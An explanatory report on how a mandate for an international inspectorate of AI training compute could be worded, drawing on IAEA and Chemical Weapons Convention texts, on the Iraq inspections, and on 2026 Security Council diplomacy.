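# Mandates and verification capacity for international inspectorates of AI training compute

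## What an inspectorate of AI training compute would do

An international inspectorate of AI training compute would be a standing body that checks whether states and companies keep to agreed limits on the computing used to train AI models. Each party would submit declarations of its chips, sites and training runs. The inspectorate would compare these with what inspectors and instruments find, and judge whether the party complies. Its founding mandate would set out what it must check, what access it has and the consequences of its findings. The closest existing body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. As of December 2026, no equivalent exists for AI.

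### Training runs and training compute

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In a training run, a developer starts with more or less random weights, feeds the model text, images or other data, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the outputs. This takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number in a run is its training compute.

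Four quantities give an estimate of it:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of peak achieved × time

Peak speed is the figure the manufacturer gives, in FLOP per second. Real clusters fall well short of it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and the third factor corrects for that. Take 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, running at 40% of peak for 90 days. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so:

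10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A single chip working at the same rate would need almost 2,500 years, so developers link thousands of chips in data centres and split the work among them.

Because the formula is a product, a limit on the total does not fix any single factor. Twenty thousand of the same chips reach the same total in 45 days, and so do 10,000 chips that are twice as fast. An inspector who knows the number and type of chips can calculate a ceiling (here about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, at 100% of peak). But the inspector cannot determine the share of peak or the running time from an idle chip, because both depend on how the operator, the company or state that runs the data centre, used the hardware.

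The timing of inspections also matters. A threshold is the amount of training compute above which a party must declare a run, accept monitoring of it or refrain from it. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, the cluster in the example would cross it on the 29th day, and an inspectorate that visited once a quarter could easily arrive after the run was over.

Computing work is a practical thing for an inspectorate to count, though it measures danger only indirectly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by independent scientists, points out that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, cannot do without it, and that the amount used in training had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are physical and hard to overlook, and their capacity is measurable. Suppliers can also withhold chips, which is impossible with an algorithm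 once it has been copied. Few companies own enough chips, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Electricity would be a worse measure because it has so many other uses, and data and code take up too little space to find.

These arguments apply only to large runs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider only "large-scale" activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. To verify smaller-scale activity, inspectors would have to intrude on small clusters and even consumer hardware, with methods precise enough to tell a small violation from statistical noise. They concede that a frontier model may not need to run at scale to be dangerous. They also doubt that any fixed amount of compute can stay out of reach permanently,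 because chips get faster and more numerous and training methods get more efficient. On this view, an inspectorate could monitor the frontier and provide temporary protection, but other defences would have to be ready by the time that protection ended.

### The four checks

To show that no large-scale violation has happened, Baker and colleagues argue, an inspectorate has to establish four things:

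1. **Declared models and outputs came about as claimed.** A party fails here if it declares that a cluster spent 90 days answering customers' queries when it was in fact training a new model.
2. **What the party declared has the required properties.** A declaration can be honest and still reveal a breach. A party might openly report a run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP under a limit of 10²⁵ and hope that nobody does the sum, or report training data that contain forbidden biological sequences.
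3. **Known data centres have no undeclared uses.** If the operator in the example accounts for 60 of the 90 days and trains in secret during the other 30, the missing month is worth about 10²⁵ FLOP.
4. **No undeclared data centres or chip stocks exist.** This takes in secret buildings, extra clusters inside a known building, and chips scattered over many places under one party's control.

Inspectors in other fields call a declaration correct if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything the party had to declare. The first check concerns correctness, and the third and fourth concern completeness. The second compares a true declaration with the rule, so it concerns neither.

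Correctness and completeness require different evidence. Inspectors can check whether a declaration is correct by visiting the site, counting the chips and comparing the logs. To check whether it is complete, they need evidence about places that were not declared. Even a hundred clean visits to declared sites add very little to the case that no undeclared site exists, so a mandate that limits inspectors to declared sites leaves them almost unable to assess completeness.

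A reporting scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes has the same gap. Developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and companies that rent out computing power would check for the notice before granting access. The board considers this technically feasible but notes that developers can avoid some kinds of check by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. A state that owns its data centres also has no outside provider to check for the notice.

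The whole system would be about as good as its weakest check, since a party that means to cheat will pick the route where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors would detect 95% of violations under each of the first two checks, 90% under the third and 20% under the fourth. The chance of catching a competent cheat would then be roughly 20%, and better instruments in the declared data centres would not raise it.

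Baker and colleagues allow for exceptions to this rule. The least-watched route may be too expensive to take. A party can also split its violation between sites. If the threshold is T, it could do 0.6 T in secret at a known site and another 0.6 T at a hidden one, keeping each part under the threshold while the total exceeds it. To address this, Baker and colleagues propose applying half the threshold to each part separately.

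The scheme is logically sound: if all four checks hold, no large-scale use of compute can have broken the rules. There is less evidence about how well anyone could carry out each check. Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the IAEA, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They conclude that states could eventually become confident in verification, but that devices built into or attached to the chips will probably remain possible to circumvent until much more research is done. They do not address which organisation should do the checking, or how to choose a technical rule that achieves its purpose. Even if an inspectorate verified perfectly that every model stayed under a FLOP limit, the limit could be set at the wrong level.

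### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

A mandate that uses "monitoring", "verification" and "enforcement" interchangeably, as people often do, will cause trouble. Monitoring is the collection of data over time. Verification includes that collection and adds a judgement about whether the evidence shows that the party complies. Enforcement is the response to a negative judgement. For example, a meter that records 12 megawatts in a hall the operator declared idle is part of monitoring. Inspectors are verifying when they rule out the innocent explanations and conclude that the operator ran an undeclared training job. A state that then cuts off the operator's chip supply is enforcing.

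In nuclear practice, different bodies do the last two jobs. The IAEA verifies compliance and refers apparent non-compliance to states, mainly by reporting it to the UN Security Council. Baker and colleagues keep the same division and list how states might respond, from sanctions and export controls to cyber or military attack. Ideally, the threat of these responses would deter violations, so states would not have to carry them out.

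In practice, verification and enforcement overlap. A chip that blocks forbidden jobs does both at once. A list of data-centre locations compiled for inspectors would also be useful to anyone planning a strike. Many findings may be ambiguous, and for these Baker and colleagues propose escalating steps: ask for clarification, investigate the specific point, demand more intrusive checks, demand a temporary pause of the cluster, and impose partial penalties. The first steps are clearly verification and the last is clearly enforcement, so a mandate has to settle who may order the steps in between. It also has to settle how to treat a refusal of access, because a guilty party may keep inspectors out, in which case they never see the violation. Nuclear inspectors presume that such a refusal points to a real breach, and an agreement on compute could also make the refusal itself a breach.

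Copying the nuclear arrangement would send the hardest cases to the Security Council, where the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, each hold a veto.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in 2023, which covered the technology in general, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. France convened another on 23 September 2026. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic,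 proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models.

The United States flatly rejected international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he also said a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator". He pointed instead to national measures, such as the government's work with AI companies on testing new models. He had told the Council much the same a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

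China took the opposite position on institutions. A week before the meeting, its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for "all countries working together to build a global governance framework on broad-based consensus", as quoted in English in PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). At the Council, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, said that AI "should not become rich countries' and rich people's game", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted the framework soon, with the UN as its main channel, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of his speech, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also described a new intergovernmental body for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai, as the first of its kind.

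Neither Guo's remarks nor Fu's, as the agencies reported them, mention inspectors, declarations or a limit on training compute, so they should not be read as support for inspection. In a Council debate on 24 November, Fu again backed the UN as the main channel. He also warned against "erecting technological barriers" and against using technological advantage to interfere in other states' internal affairs, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). A government could hold all these positions and still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

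The United States and China have agreed to something much smaller than an inspectorate. After a summit in Washington in late September, they announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. On the same occasion, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and, of American AI technology, that he was "not looking to open it up". Each party decides what to report through an incident channel. An inspectorate exists to find what they leave out, which requires the kind of access that Trump ruled out.

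The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China promised greater cooperation on AI in its readout, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control. Neither version covers training compute. That week, Washington tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

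The Security Council is also unlikely to create an inspectorate on its own initiative. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* finds that the Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks, and that its permanent members lack the consensus to set up even a dedicated subsidiary body.

### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has inspected training compute under an international agreement, so there is no record of violations caught, violations missed or honest parties wrongly accused. Anyone designing an inspectorate has to reason from other evidence.

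Older treaties show how drafters have worded a duty to verify, and the histories of nuclear and chemical inspection show how those provisions worked when a state resisted. The cases are few, though, and the comparison with AI training is limited in an important way. Nuclear material persists and inspectors can weigh it, but a finished training run leaves the chips unchanged, so inspectors must rely on logs, power records and the model itself.

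An inspectorate can use formal models from game theory and statistics to calculate how often to visit and how many false alarms to expect, as long as the models' assumptions hold. Engineering studies describe the equipment, much of which has not yet been built. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert opinion on hardware that rival states could trust ranges from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Sensor experiments provide measurements, but under conditions that the experimenters chose. Field observation of data centres and chip smuggling covers the real world but includes only what somebody found. The budgets and staff lists of existing inspectorates show how much money and how many people such work requires. Draft agreements on AI are the only texts written for this purpose, and no state has yet had to follow one.

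## Treaty texts: how wording assigns the duty to verify

A mandate for an inspectorate of training compute must specify seven things: what inspectors check, who they are, what triggers a visit, where they may go and how fast, who bears the burden of proof, who decides that a party is in breach, and what happens after a breach. States have settled all of these before, for nuclear material, chemical weapons and missiles, and the answer often depends on a single verb.

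The standard nuclear text is the IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. It covers safeguards, the IAEA's word for its checks, in states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. Most of its paragraphs begin "The Agreement should provide" because the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states, wanted a basis for negotiation. Each signed agreement turns "should" into a duty. In 1997 the IAEA issued a model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, under which states give it more information and access. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the protocol.

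States created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to carry out the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which has been in force since 1997. The United States and the Soviet Union used no international inspectorate for the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, or for START, which cut long-range nuclear weapons.

### Shall, may, as appropriate, call upon

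"Shall" creates a duty, but treaties differ in who carries it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, sites that store chemical weapons "shall be subject to systematic verification", which obliges the state to open the site and the OPCW to inspect it. The Additional Protocol uses "shall" to restrain the inspectors. Under it, the IAEA "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the extra information that states submit.

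States do not always carry out the duties a treaty gives them. They must tell the OPCW which radio frequencies its inspectors can use and where they can enter the country. By the end of May 2025, 107 of 193 states had sent no record of frequencies and 51 had named no point of entry, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

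In a treaty, "may" gives an inspectorate a power but not a duty. The IAEA "may make special inspections" when ordinary ones do not give it enough information, and it breaks no rule if it decides against one. Drafters can also assign both a power and a duty. INFCIRC/153 refers to the agency's "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply, which makes it unlawful for a state to refuse the checks or for a director general to drop them.

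The phrase "as appropriate" lets the body responsible for acting decide whether to act. When doubts arise about a state's compliance, the OPCW's Executive Council "shall consult with the States Parties involved and, as appropriate, request" that the state remedy the situation. The Council must consult, but it can do so indefinitely without making a request.

The force of "call upon" depends on the rest of the clause. If the IAEA's Board decides that an action by a state is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can call upon the state to act without delay, even during a formal dispute between them. This prevents the state from using arbitration to delay, though inspectors still cannot enter until the state lets them in. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council may call upon states in a dispute to start "the settlement process of their choice", which only encourages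 them to do so.

### What inspectors check

Under paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153, safeguards apply to "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities". Lawyers have argued for decades about whether "all" includes material that a state never declared.

In *IAEA Legal Standards*, Daniel Joyner and Christopher Ford debated whether the IAEA's mandate in Iran extends beyond declared material. Joyner, a law professor, argued that the agency need only confirm that all declared material has stayed in peaceful use. He wrote that searching for undeclared activities applies an additional standard and is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the agency's legal powers. Ford answered that "all" materials means all materials, including undeclared ones.

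Ford's reading has prevailed in practice. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* recounts that, after inspectors discovered Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA's Board and its General Conference of member states repeatedly reaffirmed that the agency must verify completeness as well as correctness. *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), and the US Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) take the same view.

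Ford's argument about the wording of the duty is also stronger. Paragraph 19 concerns material "required to be safeguarded", and a state cannot take material out of that category by failing to report it. But the clauses on access fit Joyner's reading much better, since they give inspectors access mainly to places that the state has reported. The drafters combined a wide duty with narrow means of carrying it out, and it took a scandal and two years of Board decisions to settle what the duty was. Including the words "declared or undeclared" in the 1972 text would have settled it from the start, and the same words in a treaty on AI training compute would make clear that the duty covers unreported data centres and chips.

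The Additional Protocol gives inspectors access "to assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities". It also requires states to report much more, including research that involves no nuclear material, the use of every building on a nuclear site, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and plans for the next ten years. A compute mandate could require states to report the equivalents, such as chip orders and planned power connections, which would help inspectors notice an undeclared data centre.

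But a state has to accept the protocol separately. By the end of 2025, 144 states and Euratom, the European nuclear community, had one in force, and another 12 states had signed one but not brought it into force. *Hiroshima Report 2023* (Hiroshima for Global Peace, 2023) lists 19 surveyed countries that regard the protocol as "an integral part" of safeguards. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, insists that additional measures must not affect the rights of states without nuclear weapons.

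States with nuclear weapons get easier terms. Under the foreword to the model protocol, each of them identifies the measures it considers useful and consistent with its obligations, and its own protocol contains those measures. The United States and China are both in this group, and an inspectorate of training compute would have most of its work in those two countries. A compute treaty that copied the nuclear arrangement would therefore be weakest in the countries where verification mattered most.

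A mandate also has to define the result that inspectors report. Under INFCIRC/153, they report the amount of "material unaccounted for" in each area over a given period, with the limits of accuracy. The obvious counterpart is compute unaccounted for. In the earlier example, the chips could have performed 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP more than the declared run used, nearly five times a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Ordinary idle time could explain all of that gap, so the mandate would have to entitle inspectors to records of how heavily the chips were used.

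More usefully, the Chemical Weapons Convention varies the intensity of checking with the risk. Chemicals in Schedule 1, the most dangerous list, are subject to "systematic verification" with inspections and on-site instruments. Those in Schedules 2 and 3 are subject to data monitoring and on-site verification. Other chemical plants get data monitoring and "eventual" on-site verification, unless the member states decide otherwise. Data centres could be graded the same way by capacity.

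*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) argues that dual use is a harder problem for AI than for chemical weapons, because sarin has no civilian use while the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. But much of the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with chemicals that industry needs. States may make and use toxic chemicals "for purposes not prohibited", and inspectors check factories on that basis. AI differs because a cluster's hardware gives less indication of what it trained than a factory's equipment and residues give of what it made.

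Andersson Sundén and colleagues are more convincing about speed. They estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, which makes the procedure for amending lists important. The IAEA's Board can amend the protocol's lists of equipment and activities on expert advice, and the changes take effect after four months. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change to an annex can take about a year even if nobody objects: 90 days for the Executive Council to make a recommendation, 90 days for objections and 180 days before it takes effect. The drafters excluded the rules on challenge inspections from this procedure so that no one can weaken them through a technical change. A compute mandate could similarly put chip types in a list that a board can update quickly and rights of access in articles that it cannot amend.

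### Who inspects

Under the INF Treaty, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe it, the two sides inspected each other. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. At the IAEA and the OPCW, international civil servants do the checking instead.

Two teams used a dataset compiled by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University to find out how common each model is. It covers 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015, and one agreement can contain several. The coders recorded whether the inspectors were the parties themselves, a body that the agreement set up, or an existing outside body. They also recorded whether the agreement was bilateral or multilateral, whether inspectors had access to whole areas or to individual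 items, and what the check was for (an initial declaration, an update, the completion of a task, or a challenge).

In *Who Watches*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) found that the parties do their own inspecting in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms (95%) but in only 53% of the 38 multilateral ones. Of the multilateral mechanisms, 26% rely on a body created by the agreement and 21% on an outside body. These two kinds of institution inspect in only 21% of all mechanisms, bilateral and multilateral, but those mechanisms contain 9 of the 13 challenge provisions. If the coders counted each provision once, 9 of the 21 institutional mechanisms allow for a challenge, compared with 4 of the 78 in which the parties inspect each other.

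In the two write-ups, Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements and Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33. Neither team explains the difference. It does not affect these results, because both teams use the same 99 mechanisms and arrive at the same percentages, but anyone calculating figures per treaty would have to resolve it first.

Treaties with many parties may rely on international inspectors because mutual inspection becomes unmanageable among a hundred states, and because findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as political. Still, Chennery and colleagues go too far in calling the number of parties the "dominant predictor" of who inspects. The 99 mechanisms are not independent observations, since there are about three per treaty and drafters borrow from the last treaty. The dataset also records only what negotiators wrote, so it cannot show whether either model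 led to the detection of more violations. The two teams draw different recommendations from it. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee AI labs, and build up to an international inspectorate, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a purpose-built international organisation.

A host state will want a say in who inspects it, whoever employs the inspectors. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA must get the state's consent for each inspector it proposes. Under the Additional Protocol, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months. The state can veto an inspector under either rule, but under the second it can't block one by failing to reply. For challenge inspections, the OPCW may not put any national of the accusing or the accused state on the team. If the United States accused China of a secret training run, that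 rule would exclude engineers from the two countries with the leading AI industries.

### What triggers a visit

INFCIRC/153 caps routine inspections, which make up most visits. A site with up to five effective kilograms of nuclear material (for plutonium, an effective kilogram is one kilogram) gets at most one routine inspection a year. For larger plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the cap is 30 × √E person-days a year or 450, whichever is greater, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and annual throughput in effective kilograms. Quadrupling E from 400 to 1,600 therefore only doubles the cap, from 600 to 1,200 person-days. A similar rule for compute would let inspection effort fall behind as clusters grew, unless the drafters revised it.

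The IAEA may ask for a special inspection, outside its routine ones, if the information from a state, including its explanations, is "not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". The IAEA makes that judgement itself, without needing an accusation from another state. The same is true under the Additional Protocol, where a question or an inconsistency in a state's reports is enough to justify a visit.

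Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that accuses another of violating the treaty can demand a challenge inspection on that state's territory, which the OPCW must carry out "anywhere without delay". The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, a three-quarter majority (31 members) votes that the request is "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The inspection therefore goes ahead by default, and eleven members can ensure that it does by refusing to block it.

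The right to request a challenge inspection seems about as strong as a treaty could make it, but no state had used it as of July 2025. The OPCW reports that states asked for other kinds of mission instead, in Syria and elsewhere. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one in 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. The treaty text doesn't show whether the right has deterred violations or whether states don't use it because they fear the consequences of making an accusation.

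Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that states don't use challenge inspections when the violator is backed by a great power. For AI, they propose that an anomaly in the monitoring data should trigger an inspection automatically, without an accusation from another state. This would remove the diplomatic risk of making one, but the system's success would depend on how often the data raised false alarms.

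### Where inspectors may go, and how fast

The IAEA's founding Statute has the broadest wording. In the version printed in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974), it gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" relevant to the material under safeguards. But Fisher (2023) points out that the Statute is not self-executing and takes effect through the agreement with each state. INFCIRC/153 gives inspectors on a routine visit access "only to the strategic points" and to the records. Strategic points are agreed places where measurements are enough to keep track of the material. For a special inspection, inspectors may go further "in agreement with the State".

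The periods of notice differ just as much:

| Type of visit | Notice | Further delay allowed |
|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/153, routine | 24 hours for the most sensitive plants and stores, otherwise one week; none for a random share of visits | None specified |
| INFCIRC/153, special | As promptly as possible after consultation | Until the state agrees or the Board acts |
| Additional Protocol, place on a site that inspectors are already visiting | Two hours, or less in exceptional cases | None specified |
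| Additional Protocol, other places | 24 hours | State normally gets a chance to explain first |
| Chemical challenge, undeclared site | 12 hours before the team enters the country | Up to 108 hours after it arrives |

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the detailed rules for the last row. The host has up to 36 hours to bring the team to the site, and the two sides may then spend up to 72 hours negotiating the perimeter. Together with the notice period, that gives the state up to five days before it has to let the inspectors in. The inspection may last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.

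Five days is probably tolerable for a chemical plant, where inspectors can take samples and watch the exits in the meantime. At a data centre, the operator could stop the run and overwrite the logs in that time. Exit checks would not help, because they apply to vehicles while people may leave without being searched, and a drive that fits in a pocket can hold a model's weights. A compute inspectorate would need a notice period of hours, or instruments that had been recording before the visit.

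The rules on managed access, which protect secrets unrelated to compliance, would cause a worse problem at data centres. During a challenge inspection the state may shroud sensitive equipment "such as computer or electronic systems", log off its computers and turn off devices that display data. These measures hide mostly irrelevant things at a chemical plant, but at a data centre they would hide what the inspectors came to see. The state does have to make "every reasonable effort" to offer other means of settling the concern, and under the Additional Protocol managed access must not prevent the IAEA from reaching a credible conclusion. However, neither rule specifies which systems a data centre could shroud or turn off. A drafter would have to write a new list, perhaps one that protects model weights and customers' data but gives inspectors access to chip counts, power records and job logs.

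INFCIRC/153 bars inspectors from operating a facility or directing its staff. They may only request that the operator carry out an operation. If checking a training run required the operator to repeat part of the computation, a clause like this would leave inspectors dependent on the operator's goodwill, so the mandate should require the operator to repeat that part when inspectors request it.

Parties to bilateral treaties have also protected remote inspection by national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other sensors. In the Uppsala dataset, Andersson Sundén and colleagues count ten clauses that forbid interference with these means and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties, and they name INF and START among the treaties that made such surveillance lawful. The count looks incomplete, since the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, with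 more than twenty parties, contains both kinds of ban. A state that blinds a satellite looking at a data centre breaks the ban on interference, while one that disguises the building or its cooling plant breaks the ban on concealment, whatever the chips inside are doing.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Suppose an operator has no logs for 30 of the 90 days in the earlier example. If the inspectorate must prove that a secret run took place, the missing logs protect the operator.

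Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's Board can act if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It does not have to find that the state diverted anything. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that faces a challenge inspection has "the right and the obligation" to try to demonstrate its compliance. If it covers a machine to keep inspectors from seeing it, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the machine is unrelated to the suspected violation. The UN Security Council placed a heavier burden on Iraq, but it did so by resolution after a war.

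Such clauses would cause trouble for an honest operator whose logging server had crashed, so the drafters barred the IAEA from drawing conclusions about an inconsistency until the state has had a chance to clarify it. The state gets that chance before the IAEA requests access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. For compute, this exception would have to cover a large share of cases, because logs are so easy to alter.

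### Who decides, and what follows

IAEA and OPCW inspectors report facts, and a body of member states decides whether a state is in breach. In the OPCW's Executive Council, decisions of substance need two-thirds of all members, or 28 of 41, so 14 members can prevent a finding of breach. It is therefore easier to get an inspection than a finding. Where the parties inspect each other, as under INF and START, each government can draw its own conclusion without a vote, but other governments don't have to accept it.

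The nuclear texts also leave open two questions that Fisher identifies: how severe a violation must be to count as non-compliance, and whether states can use the dispute clauses in safeguards agreements to contest an alleged violation. INFCIRC/153 does, though, exclude disputes about the Board's finding that it cannot verify from arbitration. A numerical threshold would make the first question easier to answer for compute, but the mandate would still have to specify whether a late declaration or a broken seal is a breach or merely an irregularity.

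The wording is softer on what happens after a finding. The IAEA's Board "may" report the matter and "may also take, where applicable," the other measures in the Statute. If the OPCW's Executive Council thinks further action is necessary, it "shall" take at least one of several steps, but it can satisfy this duty by informing the other member states. The full conference of members "may" suspend a state's rights under the Convention if the state ignores a request to correct the problem, and "may recommend" collective measures. It "shall" bring cases of "particular gravity" to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, but only once the members have agreed that the case is that grave.

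The nuclear and chemical texts give inspectors no power to stop an activity they are inspecting while member states deliberate. Under the IAEA's older safeguards rules from the 1960s, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, the agency could not request a halt at a nuclear facility without an explicit Board decision. Under the chemical text, inspectors carrying out a challenge inspection may not "unreasonably hamper or delay" a plant's normal operation.

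Nuclear and chemical inspectors can work with this because stockpiles last, but a training run can end before the process does. Suppose a state requests a challenge inspection on the day the example cluster starts its run, and everyone uses the full time allowed. Notice, delay and inspection take 204 hours, or eight and a half days. The Executive Council gets a preliminary report soon after the team returns, in the second week. The accused state might not see the draft final report until 20 days after the inspection, which is day 29, the same day the cluster crosses 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute mandate would therefore need to define the evidence that justifies a temporary pause and empower someone to order one before the members have voted.

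## Case histories: mandates tested in Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran

A mandate is really tested when a state resists inspection. Iraq resisted for much of the period between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion, and the UN Security Council repeatedly rewrote its inspectors' mandate in response. Iraq therefore comes first, as the case with the fullest record of how a mandate's wording worked in practice. The histories of North Korea, Syria and Iran are shorter because the trouble in each centred on one provision.

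### Resolutions 687 and 707: disarmament in 90 days

After a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the cease-fire terms in *Resolution 687* (1991). Iraq had to accept the destruction, removal or "rendering harmless" of its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and everything it could use to make nuclear weapons. The IAEA took on the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), took on the rest. UNSCOM could also choose undeclared sites for either body to inspect. This ruled out the argument, which Joyner later made about Iran, that inspectors had to stay within the state's own declaration.

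Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held. The UN secretary-general had 45 days to draw up a plan for inspecting Iraq and taking over its weapons, and both tasks were to be finished 45 days after the Council approved the plan. Kelley (2023), a former deputy leader of the IAEA's team in Iraq, recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that UNSCOM presumed the inspections could take as little as 90 days. They continued, with one long break, until March 2003.

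Fearing that the inspections might end early, the IAEA team destroyed Iraqi centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, before it had fully examined them, and so lost the evidence of how the designs had developed. Inspectors of AI training could make the same mistake if a mandate required them to have a forbidden model deleted by a fixed date, because the weights and logs are also the evidence of how the developer trained it.

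The Council itself decided whether Iraq had met its disarmament obligations. Other states could buy Iraqi oil freely again only upon "Council agreement that Iraq has completed all actions" in the disarmament paragraphs. Any of the five permanent members could veto that agreement and keep the sanctions in place. The phrase "completed all actions" was also unclear, because one of the paragraphs obliges Iraq never to acquire the banned weapons again and provides for future monitoring, and Iraq could not complete a permanent obligation. Governments argued for years over whether Iraq could end the oil embargo by disarming or first had to demonstrate compliance under monitoring.

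Iraq's initial nuclear declaration ran to a few paragraphs and, according to Kelley, described only what the IAEA already knew. The first open conflict, in June 1991, was about access. Iraq kept a nuclear team out of several sites, and someone fired shots to stop the inspectors photographing trucks that carried material from the weapons programme. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, recounts the incident in its history, *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007).

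The Council responded in August by passing Resolution 707 by 15 votes to 0 (*U.N. Demands Full Iraqi Disclosure of Weapons Programs*, 1991). It told Iraq to stop hiding, moving or destroying relevant equipment. It also demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" and "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" (UN summary of *Security Council resolution 707*, 1991).

Inspectors had to judge whether Iraq's disclosures were complete, but the Security Council had given them no test for this. Iraq was still producing new versions of its "full, final and complete" nuclear declaration in 2003. In March 1992 it admitted that it had failed to declare more than 24,000 chemical munitions and 92 missiles, and had then destroyed them without inspectors present. Inspectors could not confirm this by counting, so for some missile engines UNSCOM compared the estimated weight of the missing parts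 with the weight of the ingots and scrap that Iraq showed it. A UN panel report reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003) records this. If a developer secretly deleted an illegal model, a compute inspectorate would face the same problem with no physical remains to measure, so a mandate should forbid deletion without inspectors present.

The new access clause did not end the obstruction either. In September 1991 Iraq held an IAEA team in a car park for four days because the inspectors would not give back documents they had seized. They eventually left with the documents, which described the nuclear weapons programme and guided inspections for years.

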